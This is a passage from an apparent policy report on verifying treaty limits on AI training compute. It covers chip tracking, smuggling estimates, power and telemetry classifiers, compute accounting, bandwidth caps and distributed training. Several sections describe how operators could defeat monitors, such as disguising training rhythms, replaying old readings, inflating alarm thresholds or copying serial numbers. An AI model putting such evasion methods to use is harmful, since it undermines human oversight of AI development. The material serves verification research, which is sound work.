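The data also contain errors larger than the quantities a monitor would be looking for. Most of the 90 percent ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of 2. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total, because Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's chips properly from the "Other" category. Sales records with serial numbers would be far more accurate, but a monitor could use them only if manufacturers or their governments agreed to share them.

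### How small a gap matters

One percent of 20.2 million is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. If each performed 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, the rate used earlier, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound is a million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents, which would reach 10^27 FLOP in about a month if they were all used together.

The next table shows what share of the stock would have to go missing for someone to reach each total in 100 days.

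| Training compute | H100-equivalents for a 100-day run | Share of the end-2025 stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.0014% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 0.014% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 0.14% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 1.4% |

Records would have to account for about 99 percent of the chip stock to verify compliance with a ban at the highest proposed threshold, and for all but about one part in 70,000 at the lowest.

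These shares shrink as the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the companies it tracks had sold by the end of 2025. One percent of the combined total would be over 400,000, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in a week.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking does not break down at any particular threshold, because the monitor follows each chip individually. They concede that a smaller number of chips is easier to steal in transit. This concession matters more than it seems, because a lower threshold greatly reduces the number of lost chips the system can tolerate, even though each chip is no harder to follow.

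### The record of chip smuggling

US export controls offer a test of how well records reveal diverted chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the public evidence and compares its own estimate with earlier ones. Those came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and from Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

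| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled to China | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker support than it looks. Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, or about 6.5 percent of the world's stock. By contrast, records describe legal trade quite well. ChinaTalk estimates China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000.

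Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. One was to add up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted that total for false or overstated claims and scaled it up for undetected cases. The detection rate, meaning the share of smuggled chips that appears in known cases, is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI's median is 25 percent, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. If every known allegation were true, the number of smuggled H100-equivalents would be about 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and about 3 million at 10 percent.

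The other method was to multiply the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each one handles. This gave about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one from the diversion cases.

Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the documented diversions. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused several Super Micro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. They alleged that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went there through brokers. They also said the front company could not have stored or used so many servers itself. No court has yet tested most of these allegations.

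The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and resembles the accounting a treaty monitor would do. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's catalog of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than four weeks. The comparison doesn't show where the missing chips went, and Epoch AI allows that none may have been diverted. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found a network of owners behind Megaspeed with possible ties to China.

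Smaller cases would still matter under a strict limit. In one case that ended in a plea deal, prosecutors believed that 1,776 H100s had reached China. Those chips could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, six times the threshold of the strictest proposed ban. A Chinese vendor told *The New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, so a single ordinary order could reach 10^24 FLOP.

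Open records alone reveal very little chip diversion. C4ADS searched Chinese procurement files covering about six months and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It also identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total. C4ADS believes both figures almost certainly understate the problem.

Mismatches between two countries' customs records can point to smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The evidence is indirect because, as World Trade Atlas notes, customs codes do not separate AI chips from ordinary processors and computers.

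Inspections can fail too. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee in 2025 cited a report that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Serial number records would then have shown nothing missing.

A treaty might track chips better than export controls do. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and the Chinese government has no duty to help the United States find them. If China joined a treaty, inspectors could count chips both where they are shipped from and where they arrive. But a government that decided to cheat would have more money, more control over its records and more places to hide chips than the brokers in these cases did.

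Changes in export rules also affect what records show. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced plans to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). Legal sales appear in Nvidia's accounts, whereas a ban gives buyers a reason to avoid leaving a record.

### Chips that shipment records miss

Renting computing power creates no discrepancy in chip shipment records. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, used servers there to build AI models, and planned to take the finished models home. A shipment registry would have shown those servers in Malaysia, where they were supposed to be.

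Such rental was generally legal under US export controls as of early 2026, before the Commerce Department moved against it in November. Its scale is unknown because cloud companies do not publish the figures. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure, close to half the world's stock at the end of 2025, is a bound on what is possible, not a forecast.

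China also makes its own AI chips, which foreign sales records do not cover. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. US officials had estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Such a large disagreement suggests that outsiders cannot yet count Chinese chips reliably.

Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate mainly on the memory available to Huawei. It expects about 750,000 chips with a slower type of memory, 430,000 with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 of a newer model with smuggled memory. The total of about 1.5 million agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's own expectations.

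Ascend chips are slower than Nvidia's H100, so 1.5 million of them are equivalent to only about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. That is still a great deal of compute for one treaty party. In theory, a year's production could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 33 days, though Huawei's less mature software would make a real training run slower.

Outsiders have so far learned something about this production from its foreign components. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of these parts in 2026. Its output will then depend more on SMIC and CXMT, whose records are in China. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, which would limit the amount that outsiders cannot count.

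Chips made before tracking began matter less when the compute limit is high. Epoch AI's data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, and leave out smaller manufacturers. Sales have grown so quickly that chips sold in the last two years provide most of the world's computing power. But about 2,300 of Nvidia's old V100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and there is no public list of who still owns them.

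New chips can also be hard to locate because months pass between their sale and use. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but were running only about 16 million, assuming a delay of three months. The other 4 million were in warehouses, on ships or awaiting installation. A registry that recorded only deliveries and working data centers would not show the location of this fifth of the stock.

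Shipment records are also less useful for monitoring the United States than for monitoring China. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. It also reports that five American companies own 71 percent of the world total. An American developer could exceed a limit without smuggling, by using chips already listed in the records, and Chinese monitors would have to find out what those chips were computing.

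### Chips that report their location

Location verification would let a monitor check where a chip is without visiting it. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware, so the server can verify which chip replied.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a thousandth of a second. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after five thousandths of a second, the signal has traveled at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is at most 750 km away. It could be in Johor but not in mainland China. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer. Replies to several servers narrow the area further but still reveal only the chip's general location, which may make owners more willing to accept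 the method.

The test proves only that a device with the key is inside the circle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies theft of the key as the main weakness. Someone who extracted it could use a small computer in Malaysia to reply in place of a chip in China. Copied labels like those in Allen's example would not be enough, because the reply has to come from a device with the right key. Current chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the test.

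A missing reply could mean that the chip broke, its owner disconnected it, or a smuggler took it. Someone would have to inspect the site to find out, so the method reduces the number of inspections but does not replace them. Manufacturers would also have to build the method into new chips or add a second processor beside existing ones, so older chips would remain uncovered until someone modified them.

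As introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. A data center operator could use it to show that its chips had not moved, but a buyer who planned to divert chips would not install it.

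## Can a monitor tell what a known data center is computing?

Finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on companies that rent out computing power, uses the term "workload classification" for sorting chips' work into categories. For a compute limit, the most important distinction is between training a model and running a finished one for users.

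A monitor outside the fence could measure the electricity entering the site and the data crossing its boundary. If a site draws full power but exchanges little data with the outside, that casts doubt on a claim that it serves millions of users. But traffic is weaker evidence than power, because text takes up very little data and an operator could send dummy traffic. Experiments have focused on measuring power.

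### The rhythm of training

A large training run repeats the same step many times. In each step the chips calculate and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Calculation takes 55 to 80 percent of the cycle, and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. Serving users produces no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive at irregular times and the software keeps regrouping them.

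Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a facility's power supply could detect this rhythm. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because one slow or overheated chip delays all the others. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs, but only 23 percent when the frequency wandered by 0.4 cycles per second.

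A method borrowed from sonar for following a drifting tone detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings of a site that was mainly serving users. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to about a third, so hourly billing records would be useless for this purpose.

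Of eight ways to hide the rhythm, only varying the amount of work in each step by extreme amounts worked well. In its strongest form, this method hid training in 73 percent of five-minute recordings. A monitor who combined the recordings over a day still caught 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with false alarms at about one honest site in 1,000. In a trial with a small language model, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 percent.

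All the power recordings were simulated. The model of power use during training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised their own model of power use during serving and have not checked it against a real facility. The method also detects any repeating schedule of the right kind, so a company running a finished model on a large batch of documents might trigger it.

### Measurements at the chip

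The signal is clearer closer to the chips, but the monitor needs physical access or readings it can trust. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a later version of the H100. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads for five seconds at a time. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power caused by the optimizer update, when the chip adjusts the model's parameters.

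In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Both teams then trained a classifier on labeled recordings.

| Experiment | Test conditions | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
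| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole facility | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | 27% detected in five minutes, 87% in a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one H200 | 97% of recordings classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, one to eight chips | 98.2% of recordings classified correctly | 43–87% detected |

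For the two chip-level experiments, the last column gives results for disguises the classifier was not trained on. This test is more realistic because an evader would try to invent a new disguise.

### Why a good score can mislead

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an accuracy of 95 percent for classifiers that identified AI training on a university's computers, where nobody was trying to disguise their work. Such a figure shows how well a classifier separates the kinds of work that people happened to run, but an evader can study the classifier before choosing what to run.

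Rahman and Tajdari measured how well classifiers detect AI training that has been disguised. Their first classifier, trained only on ordinary workloads, was right 97.6 percent of the time on ordinary workloads that were not in its training data. When they disguised AI training by varying how hard the chip worked, detection rates ranged from 6 to 96 percent, depending on the disguise. In a second round, the disguises used less memory or imitated other programs, and detection rates ranged from 0 to 91 percent.

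Retraining restored most of the classifier's lost performance. After five rounds, it detected every disguise it had been trained on and an average of 92 percent of the others. The most damaging attacks came from an evader who knew how the classifier worked. In one, the evader ran a copy of the classifier and paused training whenever the copy began to detect it. Such attacks escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time until the defenders retrained the classifier with examples of them.

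The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. At the upper end, a 100-day run would take almost 11 months, which might deter a company but not necessarily a government. The one that was hardest to detect mixed short bursts of training into long stretches of serving and adjusted only a small set of parameters. It is better suited to modifying an existing model than to training a large new one.

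Training on several chips was harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 percent of it in each of the four ways they disguised it, partly because the chips have to exchange data in recognizable patterns. This is encouraging for monitoring large runs, but they tested at most eight chips together. They also assumed that the operator could not falsify the readings. An operator who controls a chip's software could replay old readings from lawful work, and improving the classifier would not reveal this.

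### When training looks like serving

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores its answers, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers requires the same kind of computation as serving users. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, reports that generating answers takes most of the running time.

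*RollVerify* (2026) describes two ways to organize training in which a model generates answers and then has its parameters adjusted. The same chips can alternate between the two jobs, or separate groups of chips can do them at the same time. In the second arrangement, the generating chips never adjust parameters. A probe on one of them would show a model producing text, and the monitor could wrongly conclude that the text was for users.

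According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), user requests arrive unpredictably, while a training system starts a whole batch of tasks at once. The model that serves users also stays the same for long periods, while the model in training keeps changing. *Beat the long tail* (2025) adds that the developer knows in advance how many answers each round of training will require. A monitor looking for signs of training might therefore check for regular batches followed by the delivery of new parameters. But lawful batch work can also arrive all at once, and an operator could stagger training tasks to resemble user requests.

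Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no reinforcement learning, so their 97 percent figure does not cover it. A treaty would also have to specify whether the FLOP used to generate answers count toward the limit. If they do, a monitor who mistakes generation for serving could miss most of the run's compute.

### What electricity can bound

Total electricity use is more useful for setting a ceiling on training compute. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example, which draw 40 MW for 100 days, would perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP at full peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or 5 × 10^26 with 8-bit numbers. The site could not have supplied more than that for training, and it may have supplied none, because the chips could have been serving users the whole time. A site that drew little more than idle power throughout would have a much lower ceiling.

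A declaration from the operator narrows the range only partly, because the energy used per operation varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much extra work an operator could hide behind declared work without using a suspicious amount of energy. On an Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule (picojoules), mainly because of the number format. Even with 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the values the chip multiplied.

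An operator can therefore run the declared work cheaply, let the monitor assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. That work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The most an operator can hide is the smaller of two limits:

Energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

Time limit = (1 − h) × 2

Both limits are fractions of all the 16-bit work the chip could do in the period, and h is the fraction the operator declares. The least energy a hidden operation can use is 0.51 picojoules. The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about idle power, and the 2 accounts for 8-bit arithmetic running twice as fast as 16-bit. The worst case for the monitor is h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16, so the operator could hide up to 16% more work than the chip could do in 16-bit arithmetic over the whole period.

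The upper bound of 1.16 for an A100 is cautious, and perhaps no real program can reach it. In a trial on that chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of its capacity while using no more energy than an honest run. The chip's true limit therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The bound falls to 0.34 if the monitor can repeat the declared work on its own chips and knows what clock speed the operator used. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, it falls to 0.059. But no method for observing the clock speed is ready for use, and if the monitor doesn't know the clock speed, repeating the work leaves the bound at about 1.

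### Recording the declared work

Admitting inspectors to a data center can greatly improve the measurement of declared activity, but it cannot find undeclared activity elsewhere. On-site measurement of nuclear test yields, with methods such as CORRTEX, has the same advantage and limitation compared with remote seismology. Admitting inspectors to a data center also exposes more of the operator's secrets.

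*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that needs a current probe left in place but only temporary access to the chips' software. The monitor records the current a chip draws during each kind of declared work, and an alarm sounds whenever the current stops matching those recordings. The monitor therefore doesn't need examples of every way to disguise undeclared work.

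On one H200 running a small model, the method detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among periods of serving. The shortest lasted about five seconds, and the typical delay before an alarm was three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need a stricter alarm rule. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared, because any unfamiliar program can cause one.

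The original recordings are the monitor's weak point. In one test, Kimpson taught the program only what text generation looked like but used recordings of both text generation and an idle chip to set the alarm threshold. The threshold was so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign of a fault. A dishonest operator could raise the threshold deliberately by training during the recording session. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of threshold recordings completely hid the best-disguised run. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips do during the session and later test the monitor with known examples of training.

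### Snapshots and repeated segments

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed checking the training run itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes his idea of a "training transcript," which includes snapshots of the model's parameters that the developer saves during training. A verifier can then choose two snapshots and rerun the training between them with the declared code and data. If the declaration is true, the result should match the second snapshot, apart from small numerical differences.

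The verifier can repeat a random sample of segments instead of the whole run. If one segment in ten is false, 30 random checks have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false segment. If one in 100 is false, it takes about 300 checks to reach 95 percent. The developer must commit to the snapshots before learning which segments the verifier will choose.

The checks need computers that both sides trust, because the verifier handles the developer's code, data and model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this requirement "a tall order." *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists the unsolved technical problem of how to recognize code and data designed to pass the checks dishonestly.

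### Accounting for the chip-hours

A valid transcript shows that the declared run took place, but the same site could also have carried out an undeclared run. Compute accounting checks whether the declared uses add up to all the chip-hours the site could have supplied, where a chip-hour is one chip available for one hour. The table shows a hypothetical account for a site with 10,000 H100s over 100 days.

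| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available (10,000 × 100 × 24) | 24 million |
| Verified serving of users | 15 million |
| Verified training within the limit | 5 million |
| Verified idle time and repairs | 2 million |
| Unexplained | 2 million |

At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The unexplained hours could therefore have supplied 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This rules out a secret run of 10^25 FLOP at the site but not one of 10^24. To rule out the smaller run, the operator would have to reduce the unexplained hours to about 690,000, or 2.9 percent of the total.

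A cautious monitor would assume that an evader uses 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization, which raises the possible hidden total to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still below 10^25. But chips that serve users may have spare capacity. If hidden work could use a fifth of the capacity during the serving hours, that would add the equivalent of 3 million chip-hours and raise the total to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The accounts must therefore cover how heavily the chips were used as well as for how long.

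*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that, with most methods of classifying work, it is hard to show that the remaining hours are too few for a violation. Meters built into chips would help. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them weak against a determined evader because they were designed for debugging and software can access them. It says purpose-built meters still need research and development, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

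### Taps and limits on the network

Network taps copy the data passing between chips so that an analyst can compare it with the declared work. This data is more informative than power use because it can include the programs and the intermediate results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that taps could be added to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips. Engineers still have to design suitable taps or find existing ones, and researchers need a way to prove from the data that a cluster did only the declared work. Until there is substantial progress on such problems, evaders could probably get around both taps and on-chip features, according to the paper.

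A treaty could limit how much data moves between groups of chips, instead of having monitors inspect the data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the updates that groups must exchange when they train a model together.

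Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, and each training step requires the groups to exchange a two-byte update for every parameter, or 200 gigabytes in total. A group that produces 100,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, needs to send only 0.4 megabytes a second. A connection limited to 1 megabyte a second could easily carry the text, but a single exchange of updates would take more than two days. The limit would also slow reinforcement learning across several groups, because the chips generating text need new parameters after each round.

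One group could still train on its own, but with 128 H100s at 40 percent utilization, it would take more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest limit in the proposed bans. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers bandwidth limits especially promising. It says they could probably work with minor changes to existing technology and without access to the operator's code, but inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added faster connections.

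### Secure hardware beside the chip

The most ambitious proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), attaches a secure processor to each AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could count FLOP, save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the chip may communicate with. Like the location checks described earlier, FlexHEG depends on protecting secret keys and hardware from their owner.

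*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious, warning that a single secure processor is also a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much routing all data through it would slow the chip. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in their November 2026 paper on power use that the tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring software needed to trust a chip's own reports did not yet exist.

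## Do distributed training and better algorithms defeat a compute limit?

Meters and inspectors at known data centers are of little use if a developer can divide a training run among many small sites elsewhere. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a developer who stays below a compute limit can eventually build the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent.

### Why chips must communicate during training

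During training, groups of chips process different data and repeatedly combine their changes to the parameters, so that they all continue with the same model. In a large data center this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The links between servers there carry tens of gigabytes a second, more than a thousand times the upload speed of a typical home connection, which is about 60 megabits a second.

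Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections would take some 5,000 years. The training needed about 235,000 full exchanges of changes, and each would take about eight days.

Sites can reduce this traffic by communicating less often and by sending less each time. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before it combines its changes with the others, with only a small loss of quality. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used 30 steps and also compressed the changes. From each block of 4,096 values, a site sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The site kept what it had not sent and added it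 to later changes.

Developers can also divide the model itself. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model into seven consecutive stages. Each participant's computer held one stage and passed compressed results to the next over the internet. Over 40 days, 330 computers took part, many joining and leaving during the run. The network processed 63 percent as much text as an H100 data center with the same computing power would have.

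Distributed training also produces a somewhat worse model for the same compute, and the gap grows with the number of sites. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight hurt the model as much as dividing the compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, the run would need about six times as much compute to match a model trained in a single data center.

### How large distributed runs have become

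*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities that pool chips over the internet. Training by the companies is easier to detect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, an average of more than 800 MW per site. Satellites could find every site, but the monitor would have to add up their compute.

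The table shows four models that developers trained over the internet. The compute figures use the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (the *Agora* run) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
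| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. It used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, but almost half of the lowest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP. The model's test scores were close to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67 percent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66 percent for Llama 2 70B, but did worse on some tests of common sense.

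The compute used in these distributed training runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates, distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, would have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed. Bitcoin miners have gathered more equipment, worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data center capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP training run.

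That forecast says little about governments. A state that had kept thousands of chips out of its declaration would not need to recruit volunteers.

### How a treaty could respond

A treaty that monitors only large data centers gives evaders a reason to use small ones, as MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification points out. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) finds that an evader could exceed some proposed limits by using sites that are each too small to register.

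MIRI's main reply is to locate nearly all existing chips and start tracking them when the treaty takes effect, so that few remain for a secret network. The effort would have to be very thorough, because even one percent of the world's chips would be enough for a large training run. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window*, also a MIRI paper, that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and might also refuse to open military data centers to inspectors.

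Another reply is to require registration of smaller groups of chips, which makes the treaty more intrusive. Halving MIRI's limit of 16 H100s, for example, would extend registration to collections of about 24 high-end gaming cards.

In April 2026 MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes to its draft, the total memory of 16 H100s. Chips have to hold the model, or their part of it, in memory while they train it, so the limit restricts what a small unregistered site can contribute. MIRI estimates that with the limit, an evader would have to spend nearly twice as much and use five times as many sites. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

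More sites also mean more chances of discovery. Inspectors who suspected one site could look for evidence linking it to others, and any technician maintaining the sites might report them. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although a skilled evader might disguise them.

MIRI, which wrote the treaty proposal, concludes that these measures together make it "highly unlikely" that such a network could stay secret. That conclusion depends heavily on how many chips the initial collection misses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a less confident assessment, warning that large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

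### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Researchers measure gains in training efficiency by estimating how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same test scores. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. Parker Whitfill and two colleagues reached a similar figure in 2025, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an estimate of sixfold.

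Two newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year in the median trend and 60-fold in a weighted average, but the post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of tenfold.

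The last column of the table shows how long it takes, at each rate, for the compute an ability requires to fall from today's 10^26 FLOP to 10^25.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 2 years 1 month |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) | 2 years 1 month |
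| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%) | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 12 months |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) | 9 months |

Falling compute requirements also make training harder to detect. A 10 MW data center is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. Equipped with H100s, it could supply 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, that would be enough after about three years for an ability that now takes 10^27 FLOP.

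The ranges are wide because few developers publish their training compute. Comparing two models released close together can also give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall more than 200 million-fold in a year.

Some of the measured progress comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance using 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates that count only the smaller model's compute make training look more efficient than it is. Epoch AI notes that distillation alone does not let a developer surpass the larger model's abilities. If a treaty stopped the largest training runs, distillation would help developers who are behind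 catch up more than it would help anyone move ahead.

Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many of the known improvements in small experiments and found a total gain of only about eightfold at 10^15 FLOP, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implies 22,000-fold over a decade. Much of the difference may be because the most important improvements, such as the transformer, help more in larger runs. If so, new methods would weaken a low compute limit more slowly, because developers could not scale up enough to get the full benefit. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large models rely on extrapolating five orders of magnitude further.

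### Compute after pre-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then improve it with further training (post-training). When European officials drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. At that time, a model's total training FLOP was a reasonable guide to what it could do.

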